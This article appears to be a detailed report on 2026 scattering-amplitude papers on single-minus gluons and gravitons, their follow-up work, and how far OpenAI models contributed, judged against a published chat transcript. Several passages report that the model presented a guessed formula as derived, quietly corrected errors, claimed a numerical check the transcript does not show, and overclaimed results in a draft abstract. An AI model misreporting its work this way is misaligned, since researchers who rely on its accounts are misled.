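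This is a solid result about the structure of the theory, and it also shows a limit of the field's methods. Another established method, an integral over a geometric space called a Grassmannian, reproduces the common prefactor of the superamplitude but not the pattern of signs that makes up the stripped amplitude. Brandhuber and colleagues conclude that these methods need refining before they can describe amplitudes that consist only of spikes.

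*Gluons and Knots* (October 2026) derives a new representation of the gluon amplitude, starting from the supersymmetric version and the dual conformal symmetry, with a proof checked in the programming language Lean. The new form makes it obvious that the amplitude stays the same when the gluons are relabelled cyclically, which was hard to see from the original recursion. The amplitude also reduces to a single term in several kinematic configurations. The gluon paper had allowed that simpler expressions might exist outside the decay region, and this is progress in that direction. The new form also links the amplitude to Chern–Simons theory, a three-dimensional theory that mathematicians and physicists use to study knots.

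Other citations are less substantial. *Topics in Celestial holography* (2026), for instance, lists the graviton paper in its bibliography. Celestial holography attempts to describe scattering in our four-dimensional world using a theory on a two-dimensional sphere. Brandhuber and colleagues name it as one area where amplitudes of this kind might matter, because spikes at aligned momenta are common there.

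### The authors' own follow-ups

Strominger, who by then listed OpenAI among his affiliations, extended the gluon result to curved spacetime with three Harvard colleagues. In *Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS4* (Heuveline, Ruzziconi and colleagues, 2026), they study self-dual gluons in anti-de Sitter space, a curved spacetime with a boundary. Theorists like such spaces because a theory on the boundary may fully describe what happens inside. One part of each correlation between boundary fields becomes infinite when the total energy goes to zero, and the coefficient of that part is the scattering amplitude in flat spacetime.

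The flat-space amplitude is therefore a standard check on such calculations. If the single-minus amplitudes were zero, the check would reveal little about the self-dual theory. The match with the half-collinear formulas, for both three and four gluons, makes it more informative. Heuveline and colleagues leave gravity for later work.

*Single-Minus Graviton Amplitudes from Matrix Theory* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) is a larger project that uses the graviton formula itself to test a proposal about quantum gravity. Three of its four authors also wrote the graviton paper, and two of them, Lupsasca and Strominger, list OpenAI as an affiliation. The fourth is Juan Maldacena of the Institute for Advanced Study, best known for the correspondence between gravity and quantum field theory. According to the new paper's statement on AI, the humans provided the ideas, arguments and writing,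 while an internal OpenAI model helped with parts of the analysis, numerical factors and copy editing.

In 1996, Banks, Fischler, Shenker and Susskind (BFSS) proposed that M-theory is equivalent to the quantum mechanics of N × N matrices when N becomes very large. M-theory is an eleven-dimensional theory that many physicists expect to underlie string theory, but it still lacks a complete definition. An obvious test of the proposal is to calculate how gravitons scatter in the matrix model and compare the answer with gravity, but the calculation is usually too hard.

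The comparison becomes feasible if all the gravitons preserve some of the same supersymmetry, the symmetry that pairs particles such as gravitons with partners of different spin. This requires the product of any two of the gravitons' momenta to be zero. Momentum conservation guarantees this for three gravitons, and Herderschee and Maldacena made the comparison for that case in 2023. For four or more gravitons, momenta in the half-collinear regime meet the requirement. But as long as theorists thought the amplitude was zero in that regime, they had no formula to try to match.

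### How the matrix-theory test works

Guevara, Lupsasca, Maldacena and Strominger compare the two sides in four steps:

1. They make two directions of spacetime into circles. Momentum around a circle comes in whole units, so each graviton i now has two integers, Nᵢ and nᵢ. Up to a constant, the bracket [ji] is Nᵢnⱼ − Nⱼnᵢ.
2. In the matrix model, each incoming graviton is a block of size Nᵢ, and the blocks merge into one. The same process has a description as a network of strings that meet at a point. The ratio nᵢ/Nᵢ sets the slope of each string, and the strings end on surfaces called branes.
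3. Treating one of the circles as time turns the calculation into an index. An index counts the bound states of the network, some with a plus sign and some with a minus sign, and small changes in the set-up do not affect it.
4. To find the index they use a method that the string theorist Ashoke Sen published in 2012. They move the branes until the network falls apart. Each time a piece breaks off, the index gains a whole-number factor.

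A case with three incoming gravitons shows the arithmetic. Let their pairs (N, n) be (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 4). Separating graviton 2 from graviton 3 gives the factor 1·4 − 1·1 = 3. Together those two have the pair (2, 5), and separating graviton 1 from them gives 1·5 − 2·0 = 5. The index is 3 · 5 = 15. On the gravity side, the brackets are [21] = 1, [31] = 4 and [32] = 3, and the product formula gives

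([21] + [31]) [32] = (1 + 4) · 3 = 15

For any number of gravitons in the ordered decay region, each factor of the index equals one factor of the product formula. The match holds even for small matrices, although the BFSS proposal requires it only for large ones.

For this test, Guevara, Lupsasca, Maldacena and Strominger assume that Sen's method, which he developed for strings stretched between branes, also applies to the matrix model, and they say a proof would be of interest. The test also requires that the two integers for each graviton, and for each combined piece in the network, have no common factor. The direct comparison covers only the decay region. Elsewhere, the four physicists expect the index and the amplitude to agree through "delicate cancellations", but they have not checked this.

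A second calculation gives that expectation some support. The graviton paper used a Ward identity to add one graviton at a time. In the matrix model, adding a graviton with very small momentum means sliding an extra string across the network. Sliding it in from one side collects the terms of the identity in which the relevant bracket is positive, and from the other side those in which it is negative. Both routes end in the same configuration, so the two sums must be equal, and the Ward identity is half their total. In the earlier four-graviton example, where the amplitude was 24, the identity had the terms 9, 15 and 24. The 9 and 15 come from one route and the 24 from the other, so both sums are 24.

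This derivation works in every region of the half-collinear regime if the added graviton is soft enough. The graviton paper took the identity from amplitudes with two minus helicities, so a derivation from a different starting point strengthens it. But the identity does not determine how the amplitude changes from one region to the next, so it cannot replace a direct check outside the decay region.

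The same paper offers the most physical picture of a single-minus amplitude so far. When all but two of the gravitons have no momentum along a certain lightlike direction, they together form a plane gravitational wave, and the amplitude describes another graviton flying through it. Each component of the wave acts on that graviton once, at any moment along its path. Adding up all the possible moments produces one spike per component, and these spikes are the extra delta functions in this case. The wave has to be complex, so this too is a mathematical device rather than a proposal for an experiment.

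### What anyone can now calculate

Von Hippel ended his post on 4gravitons with a list of things he still wanted to know about the gluon result, including how useful it is. He asked whether it makes anything that people want to calculate easier, whether it could be the starting point for a recursion, and whether it could help in soft-collinear effective theory, a framework for collider processes in which particles fly almost parallel to one another or carry little energy.

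The result is not directly useful for collider physics, because the amplitudes vanish for real momenta in our spacetime. None of the follow-up work described here applies them to measurable processes. The proposed link with soft-collinear effective theory is so far only an idea in a blog post.

Brandhuber and colleagues recall that three-particle amplitudes also vanish for real momenta in ordinary spacetime, yet BCFW recursion builds all the other tree amplitudes from them. An amplitude can therefore be essential to calculations without describing any possible collision. This precedent shows only that the half-collinear amplitudes could become similarly useful. Three-particle amplitudes became important because BCFW recursion could use them, and it does not work on the half-collinear amplitudes. The Ward identity does build larger single-minus amplitudes from smaller ones, but so far it has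 led only to other amplitudes in the same family.

The result is useful within formal theory because physicists can now compare matrix theory with gravity for any number of gravitons in the decay region. Their previous comparison of this type involved three gravitons. The test is unusually clean because the half-collinear amplitude receives no quantum corrections in supergravity. Any correction would have to involve products of the momenta, and those products are all zero. The tree-level formula is therefore exact, so neglected loops could not explain a mismatch.

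This use depends on the short product formula, the part of the graviton paper that outsiders might most easily have dismissed as a special case. The index is also a product in the same region, and the agreement would have been much harder to recognize if the amplitude had been written as a sum over trees. Brandhuber and colleagues needed the amplitude throughout the half-collinear regime, so its nonzero value and general structure mattered more to them than the compact formula that Sotnikov singled out.

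The connection might eventually also help researchers calculate the index, which is hard to evaluate outside the decay region. The graviton paper gives an explicit, though long, sum over trees for the amplitude. If the amplitude and the index agree everywhere, that sum would count bound states of string networks, which also correspond to charged particles in N = 4 super Yang–Mills theory. This would interest people who have never worked on graviton scattering, but it depends on a check that Guevara, Lupsasca, Maldacena and Strominger have left for later.

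The gluon paper says that the structural role of the amplitudes "remains to be understood", and nine months of follow-up work have only begun to explain it. Such delays are normal in the field. According to von Hippel, only a few people had started building on the Parke–Taylor formula ten years after its discovery, and the leading figures took another ten years to pay attention.

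## The authors' and OpenAI's account of what the model did

Lupsasca wrote OpenAI's fullest description of how the graviton paper came about, its announcement of 4 March. According to OpenAI, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 Pro the finished gluon paper as context and asked for the corresponding amplitudes in gravity. The model solved the problem with a "beautiful and surprising technique", the directed matrix-tree theorem, and drafted a paper. The link to Penrose's symmetry came out of later exchanges with the same model. Most of the time between the two papers went into confirming derivations, checking consistency and writing, which OpenAI presents as a significant shift in where research effort goes.

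In the paper itself, Guevara and colleagues describe the models' role in one sentence, writing that GPT-5.2 Pro and a new internal OpenAI model both "played a significant role at all stages of this project". They do not say how the work was divided between the two models, or between models and people. They had been more specific in the gluon paper, where they credited GPT-5.2 Pro with the conjecture and the internal model with the proof. OpenAI's March announcement does not mention the new internal model.

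Readers can check part of both accounts against the 110-page transcript that OpenAI (2026) published. Twelve replies in the transcript have recorded thinking times, which total about five and a half hours. The transcript does not identify who typed the prompts. OpenAI released no comparable record for the gluon paper, an omission that drew complaints.

### What the humans supplied

The user began the conversation by pasting in the full source text of the gluon paper and telling the model to read it and understand its two appendices "to the maximum precision". Those appendices derive the gluon recursion and the identity used to handle several iε terms at once. After half an hour, the model returned a step-by-step summary of both.

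The next prompt contains most of the physics that humans supplied. The user wrote that the manipulations would be the same as for gluons apart from two changes, and gave both. The first was the Berends–Giele recursion for gravity, with its unrestricted splits and squared bracket. The second was a new list of consistency checks, which required the amplitude to stay the same under any relabelling of the gravitons and to obey Weinberg's soft theorem, for which the user typed out a formula. The user ended the prompt by wishing the model luck and calling it a brilliant theoretical physicist.

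OpenAI's announcement does not mention that the model received the starting equation and the tests, so a reader could easily conclude that it set up the gravity calculation by itself. The model's task was to solve that equation, a recursion, in the half-collinear regime, and much of the work remained even with the recursion in hand.

The pasted text also suggested the direction to take. In it, the gluon authors write that their construction "generalizes directly from gluon to graviton amplitudes" and that their results should transform under Lw(1+∞), the symmetry that features prominently in the graviton paper. So they expected both the extension and the symmetry before this conversation began.

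### A wrong formula and its correction

The model's first answer about gravity was a guess, labelled as a plausible target that still needed a proof. In this guess, the amplitude for one ingoing and n − 1 outgoing gravitons is a sum over all trees connecting all n gravitons, with each line weighted by the size of its bracket. According to the reply, the ordinary matrix-tree theorem would turn the sum into a determinant. The user typed "go ahead", and half an hour later the model returned the same formula, now boxed as the result of a derivation.

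The formula fails even in the simplest case, three gravitons. Momentum conservation gives the three brackets the same size, say b. The boxed formula adds up three trees with two brackets each and gives 3b², so comparing it with the known amplitude, b, would have exposed the mistake. The formula passes both of the user's checks because a sum over all trees is symmetric under relabelling and has the soft behaviour the user specified.

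Without pointing out the error, the user asked the model to calculate the general amplitude before specializing to the decay region. The model wrote down the advanced and retarded sums over trees, including the factors of 1 or 0 that the boxed formula lacked, and a recursion that combines the two sums. The user then asked it to check explicitly how the sums enter the amplitude, and accepted its offer to work out the cases of four and five gravitons. The model withdrew its first formula only when the conversation returned to the decay region. It described the formula as a "natural guess", although it had earlier presented it as derived.

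The model also made smaller slips. Its first version of the recursion divided up all n gravitons instead of only the n − 1 with plus helicity, and it changed this two replies later without pointing it out. In the explicit check, it dropped a formally infinite factor on the grounds that the gluon paper does the same, so the check was not fully independent of the earlier work. It also reported a numerical test for five gravitons, but the transcript contains no code or numbers for it.

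The user also made a mistake. The soft theorem in the prompt was too large by a factor of two, and the model found the missing ½ when it worked through the four-graviton case. It then suggested that the user could remove the ½ by doubling every amplitude, which would not help because it doubles both sides of the equation. The user later told the model to include the factor in the draft, and the Ward identity in the published paper has it.

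### The search for a short formula

By this point the model had a correct sum over trees for one ingoing graviton and any arrangement of the outgoing ones. The user asked it to simplify the sum with the matrix-tree theorem. The model replied that the theorem does not apply directly because a line's weight depends on the rest of the tree, the same reason that later appeared in the published paper. It added that a determinant might reappear in special subregions where this dependence disappears.

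The user then asked whether extra conditions would allow a simplification, and suggested trying "a particular ordering" of the z̃'s. Twenty minutes later the model returned the outlier condition and a proof that this condition leaves only the increasing trees, along with the directed matrix-tree theorem and the product formula. It also gave worked examples for four, five and six gravitons, and the mirror-image case in which the outlier lies below the average. The model had spent about three and three-quarter hours thinking since the first request about gravity.

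The model had suggested that a special subregion might exist. The user asked about it next and proposed an ordering, and the model then found the condition that works and proved the result. OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.2 Pro solved the problem is therefore accurate, though the model needed eight prompts from someone who knew the subject well. Three of those prompts only accepted a next step that the model had offered.

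OpenAI's announcement understates the model's part in the proof. The transcript already contained the main steps of the published proof before the first draft of the paper, and the authors' later work on that part was mostly checking. The announcement describes a construction that was "subsequently proven using standard analytic methods", which sounds as if the model supplied a conjecture and others proved it.

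### From the draft to the paper

The user next asked for a complete paper that imitated the gluon paper as closely as possible, with red type wherever the model was unsure of a step. The model wrote a full draft, then a shorter one that went straight to the outlier region. Finally, it wrote a section on known graviton formulas, which the user had expected in the draft. Much of this material appeared in the published version.

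| Part of the published paper | Counterpart in the transcript |
|---|---|
| Introduction | A few placeholder paragraphs, since the user said it could wait |
| Notation and definition of the stripped amplitude | Very similar text, partly adapted from the gluon paper, with one wrong factor |
| Derivation from symmetry, with its appendix | None |
| Recursion and sums over trees | The same definitions and much of the wording |
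| Three-term formula for four gravitons | A longer expression with sign functions |
| Proof of the product formula from the recursion | The same steps in the same order, often in the same sentences |
| Appendix on known graviton formulas | A longer version that writes out Hodges's determinant |
| Appendix deriving the recursion | The same argument, without the explicit general solution |

OpenAI's description of an "excellent preliminary draft" is fair for the recursion half of the paper, but the draft was not ready to publish. It has an error in the factor in front of the stripped amplitude, which is supposed to make the full amplitude change correctly when the λ's are rescaled. The model squared the corresponding factor for gluons, a natural step because a graviton's polarization is a product of two gluon-type polarizations. But the graviton amplitude contains the same delta functions as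 the gluon amplitude, not their squares, so each plus-helicity graviton should contribute a bracket to the third power in the denominator, and the draft has the second. The error did not affect the product formula because this factor equals one in the coordinates that the authors use for the calculation.

The draft also claimed too much about soft gravitons. Its abstract says that the amplitude obeys the soft theorem at leading and subleading order, the first two terms in an expansion in the soft graviton's momentum. The conversation contains a check of only the leading term, and the subleading formula is in red in the draft.

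The published paper drops that claim and uses the Ward identity instead. The first term in the Ward identity's expansion in powers of the soft graviton's momentum is the leading soft theorem, and the second has the form of the red formula. The draft therefore contained the beginning of the symmetry argument, but it proved nothing beyond the first term and did not use the argument to derive the amplitude.

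### What the transcript leaves out

OpenAI calls the transcript the initial exchange, but after the fourth reply it contains the line "Branched from Branch · GR FROM SCRATCH", which ChatGPT adds when a user copies a conversation to continue it separately. The first four replies thus come from an earlier chat, whose title suggests that it was itself a copy. At least one other version of the conversation existed, and nobody outside the group can see whether it took a different direction or failed. This is no reason to doubt the published replies, but the transcript is one selected version and cannot show how often the model would succeed if someone repeated the experiment.

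The internal model does not appear in the transcript, but it contributed indirectly to the graviton paper through its work on gluons. Lupsasca told Latent Space that the three-step proof in the gluon paper is basically what the internal model produced. The user pasted that proof into the first prompt, and GPT-5.2 Pro followed the same three steps for gravitons. Neither the March announcement nor the transcript shows what else the internal model did, so readers have to take "at all stages" on trust.

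The symmetry derivation is also missing. OpenAI says only that it emerged after further interaction with GPT-5.2 Pro, not who proposed using the Ward identity or who worked out the induction. The physicists probably proposed using the identity. Guevara had helped prove it for two minus helicities, and he and his colleagues cite two 2021 papers for the discovery of this symmetry in gravity, one by Guevara, Strominger and two others, and one by Strominger alone. Either the physicists or the model could have done the algebra.

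The transcript documents the fast part of the project in detail, but there is also no public record of the weeks of checking that shows which errors the authors found, how they found them, and how much a model helped. This is unfortunate because OpenAI's claim about the changing pace of research depends on those weeks.

### How surprising the technique was

Tree sums and the ordinary matrix-tree theorem were already standard tools for gravity amplitudes. In an appendix, Guevara and colleagues review one such sum, for two minus helicities, which Nguyen, Spradlin, Volovich and Wen published in 2010. Guevara and colleagues also thank Spradlin and Volovich, among others, for discussions. A specialist who wanted to extend the gluon result to gravity would therefore have tried trees and determinants early, as the user in the transcript did.

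Guevara and colleagues describe the proof's three steps as analogous to those for gluons: the retarded sum vanishes, the recursion collapses, and what remains can be evaluated. The only new element was the directed theorem in the last step.

Even that theorem is not strictly necessary. In an increasing tree, each graviton except the outlier has exactly one line to a graviton with a higher label. These lines can be chosen independently, and every combination gives a valid tree, because a path along which the labels always increase can't form a loop. The sum over trees is therefore a product of separate sums. In the earlier four-graviton example, graviton 1 can connect to graviton 2 or graviton 3, with weights 1 and 5, while graviton 2 must connect to graviton 3, with weight 4. The answer is (1 + 5) · 4 = 24.

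The outlier condition was the more original step. With it, deciding whether a line counts only requires knowing which side of a cut contains the outlier, instead of adding up the momenta on both sides. OpenAI's phrase fits the authors' own reaction, and a summary of the Latent Space interview also describes the theorem's use as a surprise to them. As a description of the mathematics, the phrase emphasizes the wrong thing, because the model's best contribution was finding a region where an elementary argument is enough.

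### Strominger and Lupsasca on the gluon work

The authors' most detailed public account is about the gluon paper. Strominger told the Harvard Gazette that he had carefully chosen a problem that had resisted a joint effort but that the group understood well enough to state clearly to a model. He called the outcome "incredible". Without the model, he said, the group might have found a clever trick the next day, or never. At one moment he felt he was working with a creative person, but he added that this was "all psychological". He does not expect AI to make him obsolete, but he thinks good scientists will have to retool.

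Strominger held no post at OpenAI when he said this, though he later listed it among his affiliations. He was unsure whether the group would have succeeded anyway, and a year without success does not show that people could not have solved the problem.

Lupsasca worked for OpenAI then and later. He told Latent Space that part of his job was to make the models better at physics. He had invited Strominger expecting that the attempt would probably fail and that the failure would show what to improve. By his account, the group had solved the problem with ChatGPT before Strominger's plane landed.

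Lupsasca describes the work as many parallel chats. The group gave GPT-5.2 Pro the eight-term amplitude for five gluons and asked it to simplify the expression. The model identified a region with one ingoing gluon, where the sum becomes a product of three factors. At some point it reported that it had written Python code and tried about 5,000 possibilities. The group then gave it the 32-term amplitude for six gluons, and finally asked for a formula for any number of gluons. Lupsasca regards the choice of region as a leap of insight. When asked, he said that the model had come up with it unaided, as far as he knew.

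Lupsasca and one of the podcast's hosts disagree about which step was hard. Lupsasca can imagine ordinary algebra software simplifying the individual cases, but he would not know how to use it to get the general formula. The host thinks even beginning graduate students would see the general formula as a natural extension of the simplified cases. The simplified formulas for four, five and six gluons share an obvious pattern, with one more factor each time, which supports the host's view. If the host is right, the model's more valuable contribution was to find the region and simplify the examples, much as with gravitons.

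For the proof, the group gave the internal model the problem without the conjectured formula. Lupsasca calls this starting from scratch, but the group did tell the model which region to consider. The model arrived at the same formula, which is good evidence that the formula is right but weaker evidence that the model could have solved the whole problem alone. It is also unclear whether the model was new. In February OpenAI described it as a scaffolded version of GPT-5.2, meaning the existing model with additional software, while both papers call it a new internal model. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better training and how much from the additional software and the twelve hours of running time.

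Lupsasca calls Guevara the "unsung hero" for calculating the amplitudes by hand, and says the physicists had understood a year earlier that the amplitudes are not zero. This fits poorly with his statement to the Harvard Gazette that the gluon result is the first significant discovery in theoretical physics "done by an AI". The physicists made the discovery in the paper's title, and the models contributed the short formula and its proof.

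He also said the gluon paper contains so little about AI because the authors wanted the physics to stand on its own. He compared a longer account of the AI's role to a twenty-year-old paper that describes swapping floppy disks, but conceded that they could have communicated the story better. The comparison makes sense for readers who only want the amplitude. But OpenAI also presents the two papers as evidence of what its models can do, and to judge that, readers mainly need to know how the work was divided between the physicists and the AI.

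Lupsasca says fairly little in the first part of the interview about what the models still lack. He limits his claim of superhuman ability to certain tasks and says that GPT-5.2 Pro was not quite strong enough to prove the gluon formula it had guessed. According to a summary of the Latent Space interview, the bottleneck has moved from hard calculations to asking the right questions and verifying the output. The graviton transcript supports this, since the user chose the problem, the starting equation and the order of the steps, and the model presented a wrong formula as derived. However, GPT-5.2 Pro did prove the closely related graviton formula when it had a worked example to follow.

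### The physicists OpenAI quoted

OpenAI's February announcement includes statements about the gluon paper by two physicists who were not authors. One of them, Arkani-Hamed, a leading specialist, writes that he has been curious about the highly degenerate scattering processes the paper studies since he came across them about fifteen years ago. He calls the new expressions strikingly simple.

In the company announcement, he praises AI for its use in one fiddly part of theoretical work, the search for simple formulas. He has long thought that computers might be able to automate this search, and he considers this example especially well suited to current tools. He hopes for a general-purpose tool that recognizes such patterns. He does not say that the model made a conceptual discovery.

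Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, calls the preprint "clearly journal-level research" and says he is already thinking about its implications for his own group. He has no doubt that physicists and language models can produce fundamentally new knowledge by working in dialogue, and he sees the paper as a template for validating what the models suggest, with human experts doing the checking.

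OpenAI lists only an academic post for Arkani-Hamed and for Craig. The authors thank Arkani-Hamed, a colleague of Guevara's, in both papers but do not thank Craig in either. OpenAI chose which statements to print, so these two cannot be taken to represent the field. Its March announcement of the graviton result includes no statements from outside physicists.

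## Matt von Hippel's comparison with a student project

In March 2026, Matt von Hippel went through the gluon paper on 4gravitons and asked how hard each step was and who would normally do it. He mentions the graviton paper only to say that Lupsasca had posted a transcript for it. Von Hippel went from a doctorate to a permanent research post, then left to write about science, according to 4gravitons' *Who Am I?* Quanta Magazine's *Matt von Hippel* page lists him as a contributing writer. He discloses in 4gravitons' *It Got to My Field* that Anthropic later paid him for a guest post on its site.

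Von Hippel based his March post on the paper, OpenAI's February announcement and a thread by Lupsasca on X. He interviewed nobody for it, and he says he is guessing about much of what the models did.

### What students do in this field

Von Hippel thinks every research field has its own idea of what kind of work is likely to pay off. In amplitudes, it is simplifying formulas. A short formula can lead to a faster way of calculating, which produces new and messier results that somebody then tries to simplify. Senior researchers build ambitious programmes on this, and students get small pieces of it. A professor suggests a question, and the student spends months looking for a neat formula and a way to extend it to more particles. Most of these projects are training, but occasionally one produces an idea that others build on.

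The gluon project looks familiar to von Hippel. Senior researchers noticed something odd, worked out a few cases, got messy answers and left the problem until someone eager for a project came along. In his view, the models then did roughly what a student would have done. He compares their role to Guevara's in an earlier project, when von Hippel was helping to mentor him.

### Choosing a region and shortening the expressions

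Von Hippel focuses on the internal model's twelve-hour run. He assumes that the model started from the same long expressions as GPT-5.2 Pro and that nobody intervened until it had a formula and a proof.

The model first had to restrict itself to the decay region instead of trying to solve the whole problem. Von Hippel would not expect that of a student, who doesn't yet know which partial results are worth publishing and would want an advisor's permission to solve only part of a problem. A language model might do it for a bad reason, because models often stray from the user's request, or for a good one, because a formula for one region usually helps to find the formulas for others. He could not tell which reason applied, or whether the prompt had simply named the region.

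Lupsasca answered the last point two months later on Latent Space, saying that the prompt did name the region but that GPT-5.2 Pro had already identified it. Any credit for this step therefore belongs to the public model. Nobody has released those chats, so it is still unknown why the model picked out that region. The good reason applies to some extent, since relabelling extends the formula to regions where a different gluon is the only ingoing one, as Guevara and colleagues note.

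The next step was to rewrite the long expressions for that region. With sg₁,₂₃ standing for the sign of [12] + [13], and so on, the results for three to six gluons are:

A₃ = ½ (sg₁₂ + sg₂₃)

A₄ = ¼ (sg₁₂ + sg₂₃)(sg₃₄ + sg₄₁)

A₅ = ⅛ (sg₁₂ + sg₂₃)(sg₃₄ + sg₁,₂₃)(sg₄₅ + sg₅₁)

A₆ = ¹⁄₁₆ (sg₁₂ + sg₂₃)(sg₃₄ + sg₁,₂₃)(sg₄₅ + sg₁,₂₃₄)(sg₅₆ + sg₆₁)

A numerical example shows how much shorter the short version is. Suppose gluon 1 comes in with ω = −4 and z̃ = 4, and gluons 2 to 5 go out with ω = 1 and z̃ = 10, 5, 1 and 0. The original five-gluon expression is a quarter of the sum of eight terms, here 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, so the amplitude is 1. In the short version all six signs are plus, which also gives ⅛ · 2 · 2 · 2 = 1. If the z̃'s of gluons 3 and 4 are swapped, the eight terms become −1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. In the short version sg₃₄ becomes −1 while sg₁,₂₃ stays +1,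 so the middle factor is zero and the amplitude is zero without further arithmetic.

Several people had said that the algebra program Mathematica could do this rewriting easily. Von Hippel agrees, but says it takes more than the program's standard simplify command. The long expression contains signs that do not occur in the short one, such as the sign of the bracket between the pair of gluons 1 and 2 and the pair 3 and 4. The two expressions are equal only because momentum conservation with a single incoming gluon limits which combinations of signs are possible, and the user has to enter those limits into the program.

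Von Hippel thinks most students would manage the project, perhaps after a couple of weeks of flailing around. Most of the paper's authors strike him as pen-and-paper physicists who might not manage it. He also guesses that GPT-5.2 Pro wrote Python code rather than reasoning through the algebra. Lupsasca's account of the model's work supports that guess.

### Guessing the general formula

Von Hippel then shows his readers the four short formulas and asks whether they can guess the rule for any number of gluons. The seven-gluon case is a good test. Each additional gluon brings one more factor, and the only irregularity is the second sign in the last pair of parentheses, which is sg₄₁, then sg₅₁, then sg₆₁. Momentum conservation removes even that. For five gluons, [51] equals the bracket of gluon 1 with gluons 2, 3 and 4 together, so sg₅₁ is sg₁,₂₃₄ under another name. The seven-gluon formula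 is therefore

A₇ = ¹⁄₃₂ (sg₁₂ + sg₂₃)(sg₃₄ + sg₁,₂₃)(sg₄₅ + sg₁,₂₃₄)(sg₅₆ + sg₁,₂₃₄₅)(sg₆₇ + sg₇₁)

and in general

Aₙ = ∏ ½ (sgₘ,ₘ₊₁ + sg₁,₂…ₘ), with m running from 2 to n − 1

Von Hippel calls proposing the formula pretty easy, and it was the least demanding thing the models did. OpenAI began the subtitle of its February announcement by saying that GPT-5.2 proposed a formula, so readers who judged the result by that subtitle were judging the models on this step.

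The internal model may have derived the formula rather than guessed it. According to Lupsasca, it started without the simplified cases, so it could have reached the formula through the proof, whose last step produces it.

### The proof and where its ideas came from

Guevara and colleagues prove the formula in three steps, and von Hippel is right that most of the proof is not very difficult. They first show that one of the two kinds of terms in the recursion vanishes in the decay region.

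A term of the first kind survives only if it meets a condition wherever the ordered list of outgoing gluons is cut in two. z̃ must go up to the next gluon when the gluons before the cut have a higher average z̃ than those after it, and down when they have a lower one. If the first gluon is above the overall average, the second must be higher still. The first two together are then also above average, so the third must be higher again, and so on to the end of the list. Every gluon would then be above the overall average, which is impossible. Starting below the average fails in the same way. The paper reaches the same conclusion using an identity about weighted variances.

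Once those terms are gone, the recursion reduces to a single product, which is the general formula. Each cut contributes a factor equal to half the sum of two signs, so it is their common value if they agree and zero if they don't.

Von Hippel's attention was caught by the use of time-ordered perturbation theory, an old-fashioned method that keeps track of the order in which interactions happen. In the gluon paper it appears mainly in an identity for combining several factors of the form 1/(b + iε). Treating each b as an energy and switching to the corresponding times turns each factor into a step that is either off or on. The sum is then the rate of change of a product of steps. Integrating it over all times leaves only the difference between the product's final and initial values, so a long sum reduces to two terms.

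Von Hippel says that none of the authors regularly uses this method, but that it has come back into fashion in another part of the field, for example in papers by Matthew Schwartz, Strominger's colleague at Harvard. If a student of Strominger's had come up with it, von Hippel would have been impressed, because the student must have been talking to other people in the department. He does not give a language model the same credit, because Strominger did not train it and its context indicated only that it was working on an amplitudes paper. The model produced an idea that fits amplitudes papers in general, but not this group's.

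Von Hippel still thinks this could be useful, since specialists easily lose touch with neighbouring specialities. The commenter Jake Harron replied that nothing is obscure to a language model, and that the rarity of such cross-overs shows how much progress is still needed. Von Hippel answered that an idea is obscure to a model if it is not typical of the kind of text the model is writing. A model that used less typical ideas would probably also be wrong more often.

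Whether the model introduced the method is less certain than the post suggests. The identity also underlies the recursion that the paper uses to obtain its expressions for up to six gluons, which OpenAI says people worked out by hand. Part of the method may therefore have been in place before the twelve-hour run. Latent Space's show notes, however, describe the proof as using a technique unknown to the authors. The chat would show whether the model introduced it.

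### Twelve hours against several months

Von Hippel concludes that the internal model did in twelve hours roughly what an unusually bright student would contribute to a several-month project, without serious mistakes. A senior researcher with the right skills could do it much faster than a student, and perhaps faster than the model. He is unsure whether any of the authors could have done so.

Lupsasca, though enthusiastic, makes nearly the same comparison. He told Latent Space that today's AI resembles an extremely skilled graduate student who can do very hard calculations when given a well-posed question but does not yet know which question to ask. He says a typical theoretical physics paper takes six months to a year. He and von Hippel disagree much more about what this level of ability implies than about the level itself.

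The contrast between months and hours somewhat exaggerates the model's speed. A student's months would include finding the region, simplifying the examples, checking the answer and helping to write it up. The twelve hours leave out the earlier sessions with GPT-5.2 Pro and the week that, according to the Harvard Gazette, the group spent taking the solution apart, checking it by hand and turning it into a paper. Even with that time included, the work took weeks at most.

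### The missing prompts

Von Hippel had to guess so much because nobody had published the prompts or outputs for the gluon paper. Readers cannot tell from the paper's brief credit to the two models, the announcement or Lupsasca's thread what people contributed and what the models did. Sotnikov, who disagreed with von Hippel about how novel the result was, shared this concern in the comments.

Unlike some commentators, von Hippel does not suspect that the paper was vague on purpose. He explains on 4gravitons that theoretical physicists do not normally list who did what or describe how they reached a result. They tidy the argument into a clean narrative, especially when aiming for a prestigious journal with a length limit. He finds that frustrating but acceptable in an ordinary paper, and "entirely inappropriate for a paper showcasing emerging technologies". With a paper that OpenAI was going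 to promote this heavily, he is much more interested in how the group got the answer than in the answer itself.

OpenAI's own announcement calls methodology a central aspect of the work, which supports von Hippel on this point. Lupsasca's wish to keep the paper about physics is a reason to make it short, but not to withhold a separate record. The group released one for the graviton paper three weeks later.

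Von Hippel asks only for about as much detail as his own last research paper gave, not for ablation analysis, in which researchers remove parts of a system one at a time to see which matter. *Refining Integration-by-Parts Reduction of Feynman Integrals with Machine Learning* (von Hippel and Wilhelm, 2025) tackled a bottleneck in loop calculations. Physicists reduce a huge number of integrals to a few by solving a system of equations, and they need a rule for choosing which equations to include. Von Hippel and Wilhelm had a language model write short programs that make this choice, kept the best ones and fed them back to the model for improvement.

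They printed the program that served as the initial prompt, and several of the programs that came out. A reader can see, for instance, that the model labelled one quantity as a count of non-zero entries when the code actually computes their sum. They also repeated the experiment with an almost empty prompt:

| Starting prompt | Choices of equations at the start | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed, with the relevant quantities already defined | 2,148 | 88 |
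| Almost empty | 14,588 | 476 |

The best existing rule needed 92, and fewer is better. With the detailed prompt, the method slightly beat that rule, but with the almost empty prompt it got stuck far above 92. The comparison gives a rough idea of how much the human hints helped. Nobody has published a similar comparison for the gluon or the graviton paper.

Without the prompt, von Hippel could not know that the group had specified the region in it for the internal model, so he devoted part of his assessment to a choice the model did not have to make.

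### What the graviton transcript answers

Von Hippel ended with questions he would ask the authors if he were covering the story as a journalist. One is about the formula's usefulness, and the rest are about the division of labour. The graviton transcript contains answers to some of them for the second paper.

| Question | Gluon paper | Graviton paper |
|---|---|---|
| What was the prompt, and how much did the model do with it? | No published prompt; Lupsasca says it specified the region but not the formula | The transcript answers this for the main calculation |
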